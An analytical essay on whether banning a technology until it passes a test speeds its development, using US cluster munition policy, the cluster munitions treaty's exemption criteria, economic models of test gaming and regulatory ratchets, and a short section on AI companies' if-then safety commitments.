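# Does banning a technology until it passes a test speed up its development?

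## What a conditional permission is, and what "speeding up" means

Some rules forbid a technology until it passes a test. In June 2008, Robert Gates, then US Secretary of Defense, signed one for cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and artillery shells that open in mid-air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area. Some submunitions fail to explode on landing and can kill people who come across them decades later. The policy's central requirement was that any cluster munition US forces used after 2018 must leave less than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) calls this requirement "unwaiverable". The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* (2017) reported that the Pentagon abandoned it in November 2017, before it took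 effect.

A conditional permission forbids a technology until it meets stated criteria and allows it afterwards, while a categorical ban forbids it however well it performs. In 2008 US officials preferred a condition to a ban partly because they expected engineers to respond to it. In May of that year, Stephen Mull of the State Department said that Washington wanted "to pursue technological fixes" so that weapons would no longer be live once a war was over, in remarks quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It is hard to establish whether conditions really prompt such work.

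Any conditional permission has four parts: what it forbids, the criterion, who tests, and what passing is worth.

The 2008 policy forbade the Defense Department to use, sell or transfer the failing weapons after 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* (2008). The definition of what a rule covers matters as much as the list of forbidden acts, because a manufacturer can sometimes escape the rule by building something outside the definition. The U.S. State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), written for allied governments, gives the example of the SMArt 155, a German artillery shell. The shell was a cluster munition under the broad American definition but not under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the treaty that more than 100 countries had just agreed to in Dublin.

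The criterion is the measurable requirement that must be met before the permission applies. Here it is a maximum dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode as intended. Small differences in wording change what engineers have to build. The U.S. State Department's *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) gives the limit as 1 percent unexploded "after arming" and "across the range of intended operational environments". Miles (2008), writing for the Pentagon's press service in *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage*, wrote that 99 percent of submunitions would have to explode on contact. A submunition that lands intact and destroys itself a minute later would meet the State Department's requirement but not the one Miles described.

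Each branch of the armed forces was to check its own weapons, including after real use, and take remedial action if they did not meet the standard. In US drug approval, by contrast, an outside agency, the Food and Drug Administration, makes the decision.

The value of passing a test depends on how much buyers want the product and on what happens to products that fail. American officials said cluster munitions made up as much as 50 percent of tactical indirect fire support in some cases, so a compliant weapon would have had a large and willing customer. But until the end of 2018, commanders could approve the use of old stock above the limit, so for ten years a contractor with a better fuze was competing with ammunition that the forces had already paid for.

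### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the rule speeds up the technology may want to know whether total investment in it rises, or whether investment shifts toward meeting the criterion, for example from longer range to better fuzes. Or they may care mostly about whether the harm that prompted the rule falls.

The answers can differ. An army with a fixed ammunition budget can spend less on range and more on fuzes, leaving total spending unchanged. A manufacturer that finds the test too hard can leave the business, and then investment and harm may both fall. Harm can also stay the same even if engineers lower the dud rate, because the number of duds on the ground also depends on how many submunitions are fired. US and British forces used an estimated 1.8 to 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. At a dud rate of 10 percent, that many would leave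 180,000 to 200,000 duds; at 1 percent, 18,000 to 20,000. But if commanders fired ten times as many because the weapons were reputed to be safer, there would be as many duds as before.

There are other ways a product can pass the test while the harm remains. The dud rate is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the harm the rule is meant to reduce. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) criticized this proxy, arguing that a limit on failure rates would not prevent unacceptable harm to civilians. Submunitions that work as designed also kill civilians when soldiers fire them into places where people live.

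Firms may also game the test, which means improving the measured result without a matching reduction in harm. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese cites Volkswagen, which evaded the US limit on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Coglianese argues more broadly that rules that set an outcome but not a method leave firms free to look for the cheapest way to pass the test.

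The test-field gap is the difference between performance in the official test and performance in real use. Some manufacturers claim that 2 to 5 percent of their submunitions fail, while mine clearance specialists have frequently reported 10 to 30 percent. Such a gap can appear without cheating, because mud, tree branches and the age of the munition all affect reliability. A gap that widens after a rule takes effect is more suspicious. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* treats a widening gap in European fuel-economy ratings as evidence of gaming.

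### Faster than what?

Saying that a rule speeds something up means that it happens faster than it would have otherwise. The two natural alternatives to compare the rule with are a categorical ban and no rule at all.

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies would spend $100 million a year on developing cluster munitions if there were no rule, including $5 million on fuzes. Under a ban that everyone obeys, they would spend nothing. Under a conditional permission, they would spend $60 million, including $40 million on fuzes. Compared with no rule, the conditional permission cuts total spending by 40 percent but increases spending on fuzes eightfold. Compared with the ban, it raises total spending from zero to $60 million. An advocate who reported only one of these results would be telling the truth but could mislead readers.

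A conditional permission is unlikely to produce less investment than a categorical ban that covers development. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons as well as using them, so a country that obeys it has no lawful reason to fund the forbidden kinds. Compared with having no rule, a conditional permission could increase or reduce investment. It can discourage investment because testing costs money and delays sales, and a product may fail after years of work. But it can also encourage investment by removing cheaper rivals that do not pass, or by making a distrusted product acceptable to buyers.

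The harm comparison must also include the harm from whatever people would use instead of the banned technology. The U.S. State Department argued in 2008 that a ban would force American troops to fire many more ordinary shells to achieve the same objectives on certain missions, risking greater damage to civilians. The department was defending its own government's arsenal, and the size of the effect is open to doubt, but it was right to count the harm from the substitute.

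In 2008, both sides compared the policy with a ban. Defense officials called it "a viable alternative to a complete ban", Miles reported, while the Cluster Munition Coalition said it would allow another decade of use. Neither comparison shows what the policy changed. The United States was not going to sign the treaty, so Gates probably would not have ordered a ban otherwise. The department had also barred itself since 2005 from buying new cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent, according to the Arms Control Association. The 2008 policy therefore affected investment only through what it added to that rule, which may have been little for weapons not yet bought and more for the old stockpile.

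### Add-ons and improvements to the technology itself

A manufacturer can meet a limit on soot from a diesel engine by putting a filter in the exhaust pipe, without changing the engine. Environmental economists call the filter an end-of-pipe technology and contrast it with cleaner production, in which a firm changes its process so that it pollutes less to begin with. Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2004), in *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production?*, note that changing the process often has both environmental and economic advantages. A rule that firms meet with filters speeds up the development of filters rather than engines.

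A rule might forbid a weapon until it can tell soldiers from civilians. An army would want that ability even without the rule, because it makes the weapon better at finding its targets. Money spent on passing the test therefore goes into the weapon's central function. The rule gives developers a target for improving the weapon itself, which suits people who want a more discriminating weapon but works against those who want the weapon not to exist.

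A rough way to sort criteria is by whether the developer would pay for the required feature if nobody demanded it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has both kinds among the criteria for its exemptions. They include the ability to detect and engage a single target, which improves the weapon, and an electronic mechanism that destroys or deactivates a submunition after a failure, which is an add-on.

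The American 1 percent criterion is harder to classify as an add-on or a core improvement. A more reliable main fuze would lower the dud rate and make the weapon more effective. A backup that blows up the duds afterwards could also lower the rate, but it does little for the attacker. The U.S. State Department told its allies that the policy imposed no specific requirements beyond the standard itself. So the wording of a criterion does not always determine whether it is an add-on or a core improvement. Often that depends on which route is cheaper.

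### Permissions that open and restrictions that close

Under the rules described so far, a technology is banned, either from the start or from a set date, unless it passes a test. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, describes the strict version, called approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US regulates new drugs and new types of aircraft this way.

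Other rules allow the technology by default and restrict it only if a test reveals a dangerous capability. The difference matters most when the test is inconclusive. Under a ban that lifts only when the product passes, an unclear result keeps it off the market, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. If the product is allowed by default, it stays on sale, and the developer has a reason not to test too thoroughly.

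AI companies' if-then commitments combine the two. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay its work if necessary until they are. His example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Reaching that level of ability, the capability threshold, suspends the permission until the company has safeguards under which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice and thieves would be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company that cannot manage this should not release the model or even store it.

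Such a commitment therefore needs two tests, one of the model's abilities and one of the safeguards. Karnofsky hopes that companies will compete on safeguards, since strong ones would let them return to the market. But the same company gains from never finding that its model has crossed the ability threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports this as one of the justifications for the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

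Anthropic (2026) says that its preset thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that it applied the relevant safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. The rewritten policy adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". The company had revised this policy four more times by July 2026.

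## When a firm invests in passing the test, and what it buys

Whether a firm invests in passing the test depends on how much passing is worth to it and how hard the test is. A small model with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Let V, the value of passing, be the extra profit the firm earns if its product meets the criterion instead of failing it. Let x be the amount the firm spends trying to pass. The chance of passing is 1 − e^(−x/k), where e is about 2.718 and k is the difficulty of the test. A firm that spends nothing has no chance of passing, one that spends k has a 63 percent chance, and one that spends 2k has an 86 percent chance. Each dollar adds less to the chance than the one before it, and no amount of money makes success certain.

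The firm's expected profit is V(1 − e^(−x/k)) − x. If k is smaller than V, the firm should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when (V/k)·e^(−x/k) = 1, so x = k·ln(V/k), where ln is the natural logarithm. If k is at least V, even the first dollar adds no more than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose passing is worth $100 million. All the amounts below are in millions of dollars.

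| Difficulty (k) | Best spending | Chance of passing | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 95% | 80 |
| 20 | 32 | 80% | 48 |
| 37 | 37 | 63% | 26 |
| 60 | 31 | 40% | 9 |
| 90 | 9 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The firm's spending rises with the test's difficulty, k, peaks when k is about 37, and then falls. An easy test costs little to pass. As the test gets harder, the firm has to spend more to keep a decent chance of passing, until the odds are too poor to justify the expense. Spending is therefore a bad guide to how well a regulator has set the criterion. The firm spends almost the same at a difficulty of 20 as at 60, but it is twice as likely to pass at 20.

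The regulator usually knows less about the difficulty than the firm does, so it can easily set the criterion too high. It can get firms to invest again without loosening the criterion. If a government promised a large order that doubled V to 200, a firm facing a difficulty of 100 would go from spending nothing to spending 69, with an even chance of success.

Under a categorical ban, V is zero because a product can't be sold even if it passes, so the firm spends nothing on passing. V is also zero when there is no rule, since the product sells whether or not it would pass. A conditional permission makes V positive because products that pass earn more than products that fail. Anything that narrows this difference in income, such as continued use of old stock, weakens the incentive to pass.

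Firms also differ in how far they are from passing. Suppose two firms each have 100 to gain, but one faces a difficulty of 20 and the other 60. Together they spend 63. If the regulator tightens the criterion so that both difficulties double, the stronger firm raises its spending from 32 to 37, but the weaker one gives up, and total spending falls by about two-fifths. The fall would be smaller if the stronger firm expected to inherit its rival's customers, because passing would then be worth more to it.

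There is little general evidence on how the strictness of regulation affects innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, a literature review covering several industries, reports some evidence that strict and disruptive rules lead to more radical innovation, while gradual tightening leads to small improvements. This is consistent with the rising part of the curve, but a regulator can't use it to tell where the curve turns down.

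### Real improvement and gaming

Suppose a firm decides to pass a test that requires a score of 10. It can earn points by reducing real harm (a) or by gaming the test (g), and the test measures only the total, a + g. Reducing harm costs c_a·a²/2 and gaming costs c_g·g²/2, so each further point of either kind costs more than the last.

The mix is cheapest when the next point costs the same from either source, or c_a·a = c_g·g. Since the points must add up to 10, a = 10·c_g/(c_a + c_g). The table keeps c_a at 4 and makes gaming progressively more expensive.

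| Cost of gaming (c_g) | Real improvement (a) | Gaming (g) | Total cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 160 |

All three firms report a score of 10, but the test-field gap, which here equals g, is four times as large for the first firm as for the last. Reynaert (2020) found in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* that carmakers used both methods under a European emission standard.

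A regulator can raise the cost of gaming with surprise inspections or heavy fines, and an engineer's reluctance to cheat raises it too. But gaming also makes permission cheaper to get. Without gaming, a score of 10 would cost this firm 200, five times what it pays when gaming is cheap. If passing is worth 120, the firm will pass when c_g is 1 or 4 and drop out when c_g is 16. Better enforcement would then take the product off the market instead of improving it. Harm might still fall, depending on what people use instead.

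If the required score doubles to 20 while gaming stays cheap, real improvement rises from 2 to 4 and gaming from 8 to 16. The official score then overstates real improvement by 16 points instead of 8. This wider gap doesn't prove that the rule has failed, because the stricter test still reduces harm.

These exact splits depend on the shape of the cost curves. Every firm in the model games the test a little because the first points from gaming are almost free. If every point from a given source cost the same, the firm would get all its points from the cheaper source. The model also leaves out firms that avoid needing a score by redesigning a product to fall outside the rule, called circumventive innovation in the literature review.

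### What the theory of incentive pay adds

Employers have a similar problem when they pay for what they can measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the exam.

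In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer values all of them but can measure some better than others. A bonus for a measured task encourages effort on it, but if the tasks compete for the worker's time, the bonus also draws effort away from whatever the employer cannot measure. The harder the neglected task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. If work on one task makes the other easier, a stronger bonus makes sense.

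Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Among contracts that pay a base sum plus an amount proportional to measured performance, they prove that the best one includes no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk. A bonus would lead the contractor to put all effort into finishing on time, and they assume that a job done without care is worthless. With a fixed fee, the contractor does not mind how the hours are divided and is willing to do what the homeowner wants.

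The proof assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus, which is hard to carry over to regulation. The equivalent of a fixed fee would be permission without a test, and a firm whose product harms strangers may have little reason to make it safer unprompted. Permission is also all or nothing, while the bonuses in the proof are proportional. So the theorem does not show that regulators should give up testing. But its more general lesson still applies, that a test is less useful when work on reducing the harms it misses competes for the same engineers and money as work on the harms it measures.

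Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies pay based on something other than the employer's actual goal. Baker shows that these contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who does not mind risk, and that their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the goal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation of the model, the worker puts effort into the wrong circumstances because the employer cannot tell the circumstances apart, so the employer weakens the incentive.

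A weapons maker could do the same thing without cheating. Suppose the official trial is on hard, dry ground and most of the danger to civilians is in mud. The firm could spend its whole budget on a fuze for hard ground, and the fuze would be more reliable there. A regulator choosing a proxy needs to know whether the work that raises the score also reduces the harm. A past correlation between score and harm is not enough, because it comes from a time when nobody was trying to raise the score.

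### When the regulator can change the rule

Both worked models keep the criterion fixed while the firm works. In practice, regulators often revise a criterion after seeing what firms have achieved, and firms plan for that.

A firm that finds a cheap way to halve its emissions may end up worse off than if it had found nothing, because a regulator that learns of the method may make the cut compulsory and then ask for more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, describe a related danger for regulated utilities, whose investments become vulnerable to appropriation once the company can no longer reverse them.

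Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied the ratchet argument to technology-forcing standards, which demand more than existing technology can achieve by a set deadline. According to Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao showed that an industry has reason to invest too little when three conditions hold: the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve, and the firms choose their investment jointly, as if they were one company.

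Puller's own model shows why that last condition matters. In it, a regulator announces a standard, and firms then invest in making it cheaper to meet. The regulator sees the results and may revise the standard, and then the firms compete for customers. Everyone knows everyone else's costs, so the model's results don't depend on hidden information.

With a single firm, the ratchet effect is strong. In Puller's numerical example, a regulator bound by its original announcement requires the firm to eliminate 90 percent of the harm per unit of output, and the firm invests in innovation. If the regulator is free to revise, the firm does not innovate and the regulator requires only 77 percent. Society then gets 83 percent of the possible benefit of regulation, compared with 98 percent when the regulator is bound.

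With two competing firms, the difference almost disappears, and society gets 99 percent of the possible benefit even when the regulator is free to revise the standard. If one firm held back, the other could innovate and prompt a tighter standard that raised its rival's costs. That possible advantage largely offsets a firm's fear that innovating will lead to a tighter standard.

A regulator's freedom to revise the standard can even increase innovation when one firm can comply much more cheaply than the other. The stronger firm may innovate heavily to obtain a standard that drives its rival out. This happens only when the cost gap is within a certain range. If the weaker firm is only slightly behind, the regulator relaxes the standard to protect competition, so the leader gains little from further innovation. If it is very far behind, the regulator prefers not to regulate at all.

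This argument holds only if the market has few firms, all of them face a single standard, the regulator tightens that standard when technology improves, and rivals cannot easily copy innovations. In Puller's example, innovation falls to zero once 80 percent of each firm's technology spills over to the other. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the chosen equations, so the percentages are only illustrations. The direction of the effect also depends on the type of rule. Under a pollution tax, the regulator would respond to better technology by lowering the tax, which would also help the innovator's rivals.

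Firms can also refuse to invest, hoping the regulator will give way. In *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, Gersbach and Glazer (1999) analyze regulations that work only if firms make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of complying. If the firms do not invest, enforcement becomes so expensive that the regulator abandons the rule.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, explains why a firm makes no early investment if it is certain that the government will lower the standard. The firm can improve its product through early investment or through costlier last-minute changes, such as restricting which models it sells. If it has done little by the deadline, a government that cares about the whole country's welfare will lower the standard to what the firm has already achieved plus an affordable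 amount of late change. The firm has to make the same amount of late change however much it invested earlier, so early investment saves it nothing.

A little doubt about relief changes this considerably. If the cost coefficient for late changes is three times that for early investment, then under Kleit's formula a firm that thinks relief is 50 percent likely still makes 80 percent of the early investment that would be best for society. The figure falls to about 31 percent only when the firm thinks relief is 90 percent likely.

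Kleit argues that the bureaucracy is one source of such doubt. The agency that enforces a standard depends on a legislative committee for its budget, and the committee's members often sought their seats because they wanted the regulation. The agency therefore prefers to enforce the standard even when doing so is bad for the country. A president may want to intervene, but firms do not know whether the president has enough control over the agency to do so. A president who has that control may hide it by refusing relief, because firms that saw relief granted once would learn that they need not invest next time.

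Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem, but tradeable permits can, even if nobody ends up trading them. This is probably because a firm is tempted to invest when its rivals refuse to, since it could sell them its spare permits at a high price. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) explores another solution, in which taxes on some firms fund subsidies to others.

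Holding out works only if enforcement would hurt the regulator or the public more than giving way. Car manufacturers have this leverage because a government that refused to let them sell cars would close factories and leave buyers without cars. The developer of a new product usually has much less, because if it doesn't invest, the product stays banned and nobody loses anything they already had. It could still gain leverage if people badly wanted the product, as patients may want a first treatment for a fatal disease.

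### Predictions for the cases

If difficulty works as in the spending model, a tighter criterion should lead firms that are close to passing to invest more and firms that are far from it to withdraw. Firms should also invest more when products that fail are taken off the market. A fair check of these predictions needs an estimate of difficulty made before anyone passed or failed. Otherwise, people can explain any failure afterwards by saying the test was too hard.

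Where firms can game the test cheaply, test results should improve faster than performance in use, and the gap should widen as the test gets stricter. Once inspectors start checking products in the field, the gap should shrink and the cost of passing should rise, and some firms may leave the market. If the gap stayed stable while test results improved rapidly, that would be evidence against gaming, even if the gap was large to begin with.

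When regulators revise standards based on what firms achieve, a dominant firm or a closely cooperating industry will probably be slow to reveal improvements. A firm with a lead that its rivals can't copy will probably ask for stricter rules, as Whirlpool did after investing in more efficient refrigerators. Puller suggests comparing regulators who differ in how firmly they can commit to a standard.

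Deliberate refusal to invest is harder to detect, because a firm that cannot pass and a firm that will not try both tell the regulator that the standard is impossible. The regulator may be able to distinguish them after refusing relief, since a firm that was holding out can start investing, while one facing an impossible test has to abandon the product. Independent suppliers can also provide evidence, because a company that sells only the missing component has a strong incentive to show that it works. Firms are likely to request relief late, when they no longer have time to redesign, as US carmakers did with fuel-economy standards in 1984 and 1985. Those requests are likely to succeed more often for products that people already depend on than for products that have never been on sale.

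## Redesigning a forbidden product to fit the rule: cluster munitions

Most of the munitions that could not meet Gates's 1 percent criterion were Dual-Purpose Improved Conventional Munitions, or DPICMs. DPICMs are shells and rockets full of grenade-sized submunitions that can pierce armor and throw fragments at people. According to *The king of battle gets stronger* (Burke, 2017), the US Army made two 155-millimeter versions between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, one holding 88 grenades and the other 72. A time fuze opens the shell above the target and pushes the grenades out. As each grenade falls, a ribbon unfurls behind it and a screw backs out, which arms the grenade. It should then explode on impact.

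Any of these steps can fail. The fuze needs a hard, flat surface to work properly, and armed grenades sometimes collide in the air and explode, leaving duds, according to ARDEC's *Cluster Munition Replacement Technologies (CMRT) S&T Concepts*, a set of slides from the Army's weapons research center. Army Times puts the dud rate of American DPICM at 2 to 14 percent. At that rate, a shell with 72 grenades leaves between one and ten live grenades on the ground.

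Unexploded submunitions kill soldiers as well as civilians. They killed at least 25 American troops in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Jenzen-Jones's *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021). Unexploded remnants account for three-quarters of the more than 24,800 deaths and injuries that monitors have recorded since the 1960s, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026); the rest happened during attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, one of the highest annual totals on record.

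The cheapest fix would be to add a backup fuze that blows up any grenade whose main fuze fails. The Army tried this, but the backup relied on some of the same steps as the main fuze. ARDEC calls this a series architecture and says it severely limits the chance of getting the share of duds below 1 percent.

As an invented example, suppose 3 percent of grenades fail at a step that both fuzes share, and each fuze fails another 5 percent of the time on its own. Both fuzes fail on their own only 0.25 percent of the time, but the dud rate is still about 3.2 percent, and even a perfect backup could not bring it below 3 percent. If each fuze instead has its own copy of the shared step, so that the two fail independently, each fails about 7.9 percent of the time, but both fail together only 0.6 percent of the time. The grenade now passes with parts no more reliable than before, but its fuzes take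 up more room, so fewer grenades fit in the shell.

### The treaty's five criteria

The countries negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions could have set a maximum dud rate. Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted to ban only old types with high dud rates, according to the online course unit *Humanitarian Arms Control I*. Their case weakened in 2007, when researchers reported that a modern Israeli submunition with a self-destruct device had failed far more often in Lebanon than its supporters claimed.

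The text that the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) adopted in Dublin instead lists features of the weapon. A munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each escapes the ban if it has all five of these characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
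3. Each submunition's design enables it to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, separate from its main fuze.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable by irreversibly using up an essential component such as a battery.

An inspector can check the first two criteria by counting and weighing the submunitions, and the other three mostly from design documents, without firing thousands of submunitions into mud to measure how many fail. But a weapon can meet all five criteria and still leave duds.

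Sensor-fuzed weapons come closest to meeting these criteria. Their submunitions descend slowly, on a parachute or small wings, and scan the ground in a narrowing spiral with infrared sensors and often radar or a laser. If a submunition finds something that matches its stored profile of an armored vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the roof. Otherwise, it destroys itself. Older models have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

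Jenzen-Jones checked five of these weapons against the treaty. All five have single-target detection and electronic self-destruction, and all appear to have self-deactivation, although this is unconfirmed for the Russian one. Whether each is legal therefore depends on the number and weight of its submunitions.

| Weapon | Origins | Submunitions | Weight of each | Outside the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
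| SMArt 155 (Germany) | Development from 1989 | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| BONUS (Sweden and France) | Work began in early 1980s | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SADARM (United States) | Development from 1984 | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
| CBU-97 and its guided version, CBU-105 (United States) | Production from 1992 | 40 | 3.4 kg | No |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | Developed in the 1980s | 15 | 17.3 kg | No |

The CBU-97 is a bomb that releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four disc-like explosive "skeets". Its maker, Textron, did not regard the skeets as submunitions. On that reading, the canisters would be the submunitions, and at 29 kilograms each they would be too heavy for the treaty to cover. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading because the skeets fit the treaty's definition of an explosive submunition.

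Legality under the treaty depends on the whole weapon. A bomb containing fifteen of the Russian submunitions is illegal, but Jenzen-Jones concludes that a rocket carrying five of them is legal.

### Were the criteria drawn around existing products?

The exempt weapons were all in development at least 19 years before the treaty, and the German, Swedish and French armies had fielded theirs by the early 2000s, so the exemption didn't force anyone to invent anything. According to *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, the definition was meant to cover every cluster munition that posed a humanitarian problem while excluding sensor-fuzed weapons with few submunitions and higher reliability. Germany, France and Sweden joined the treaty and could keep their shells.

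The exact limits also fall in gaps between products. Among Jenzen-Jones's five weapons, the legal ones carry two submunitions and the illegal ones at least 15, so a limit of five or twelve would have sorted them the same way. Any minimum weight between 3.4 and 6 kilograms would have separated the skeet from the lightest legal submunition. This fits the suspicion that negotiators started with a list of weapons and chose limits to match, but it doesn't prove it. Negotiators who wanted to allow only weapons with a few large, target-seeking submunitions might have chosen the same numbers.

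Critics call the number and weight limits arbitrary. Jenzen-Jones quotes one who argued in 2009 that neither can be shown to avoid indiscriminate effects or reduce the risk from duds. The argument is more persuasive about weight than about number. Unlike a limit on the dud rate, a limit of nine submunitions per shell guarantees that each shell leaves at most nine duds, however badly the fuzes perform in the field.

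A maker of a banned weapon could try to redesign it to meet all five criteria. Jenzen-Jones describes one way to do this for the CBU-97, which is to make each skeet heavier than 4 kilograms and drop the canisters singly, with four skeets in each. American planners had considered dropping single canisters, but Textron later left the business.

Another way to fit the rule was to stop using submunitions. Israel Military Industries (IMI) had made many kinds of cluster shells. Although Israel never joined the treaty, IMI's catalog entry in *Israel at ADEX 2016* (IMI Systems, 2016) advertises a 155-millimeter shell, the M454, as complying "with the Oslo Convention", a common name for the treaty. The M454 releases a single warhead on a parachute, which explodes about 3 meters above the ground and throws out more than 7,000 steel balls. *Comprehensive Advanced Artillery Solutions* (Schirding, 2019),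 a sales presentation from after Elbit Systems bought IMI, says the company needed new products "to Replace the Restricted Projectiles". It claims that the shell has at least a 75 percent chance of killing exposed infantry across 6,400 square meters, compared with 1,250 for an ordinary shell.

So a categorical ban can also steer investment, as long as its definition still permits a similar product. If the M454's only warhead fails, the shell leaves one dud instead of several. But civilians within the 6,400 square meters it covers are no safer than they would be under a cluster shell that covers the same area.

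### The American deadline

The 1 percent limit on new purchases dated from a 2001 memorandum by Defense Secretary William Cohen, and a 1993 requirement for the Army's M915 shell had already allowed no more than one hazardous dud in 500, ARDEC notes. Gates's deadline for the old stock was a far larger demand. In 2004 the Pentagon reported 5.5 million cluster munitions containing 728.5 million submunitions, and it considered only the CBU-105 compliant. The policy would have forced it to give up more than 99.9 percent of its stock, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, part of a yearly survey by campaigners for the ban.

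The Army solved the problem for rockets by removing the submunitions. The Congressional Research Service reports that in December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying GMLRS guided rockets with DPICM warheads, because up to 5 percent of the submunitions were duds. Lockheed Martin then developed the GMLRS Alternative Warhead, which scatters metal fragments instead of submunitions. By the 2017 budget, the Army planned to buy 43,560 of these warheads in total. This is probably the largest investment that followed the policy, although the policy did not cover the new weapon.

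Artillery shells were harder. ARDEC began looking for a replacement in fiscal year 2010. Gorman, in *Cluster Munitions Replacement*, a 2011 presentation, said that adding self-destruct fuzes to existing grenades had not brought them below 1 percent but saw a "significant opportunity" for new technologies. ARDEC's later slides, from about 2016, repeat the same finding and describe three designs:

- DPICM-XL would carry about 60 submunitions instead of 88, each with a larger fuze whose modes work independently.
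- PRAXIS would carry four large submunitions with three independent ways of exploding: near the ground, on impact, and after a set time.
- MACE would have a single warhead and be exempt from both the American policy and the treaty.

ARDEC states its aim as weapons that are "OSD policy compliant, NOT necessarily Oslo compliant", where OSD is the Office of the Secretary of Defense. This is direct evidence that a criterion influenced research, because the engineers compared two rules and designed for the one that bound their customer.

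But the work started too late to meet the deadline. The three efforts were due to begin in fiscal year 2017 and to reach only prototype demonstrations by 2019. In October 2017, Burke wrote that the full replacement program might not finish development until fiscal year 2023, more than four years after the old shells were due to become unusable. To fill the gap, the Army planned to buy BONUS from Sweden and test an Israeli cluster shell, the M999.

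### The weapon that passed and lost its market

US export rules seemed to strongly favor Textron's CBU-105. From 2009, Congress prohibited exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded after arming. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms sales agency said the CBU-105 was the only one that qualified, so Textron had no American competitor for exports. The Monitor lists deals or proposed sales to seven governments, including 510 bombs for India at an estimated $375 million and 1,300 for Saudi Arabia.

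The Saudi-led coalition then used the bombs in Yemen. Human Rights Watch found that in at least three attacks, some skeets did not leave their canisters or did not explode, a failure rate above the 1 percent limit. Researchers also documented the bombs' use in civilian areas. Protesters gathered outside Textron's headquarters, and in May 2016 the Obama administration suspended cluster munition deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Three months later, Textron announced that it was ending production, citing fewer orders and a political climate that made it hard to get sales approved.

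In the spending model, the value of passing the test collapsed after the firm had already passed it. The US armed forces were not buying new cluster munitions and had last budgeted money for them in 2007. Foreign customers still wanted the bomb, but officials and legislators no longer treated a good test result as enough to approve a sale. A company deciding in 2016 whether to develop a better fuze would have had good reason to hesitate.

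### What the 2017 reversal changed

On November 30, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced Gates's policy with one that set no deadline. The Pentagon would keep its old cluster munitions until it had enough better ones, and senior commanders could approve the use of the old ones in the meantime. In an emergency, they could also accept more of the old type from elsewhere.

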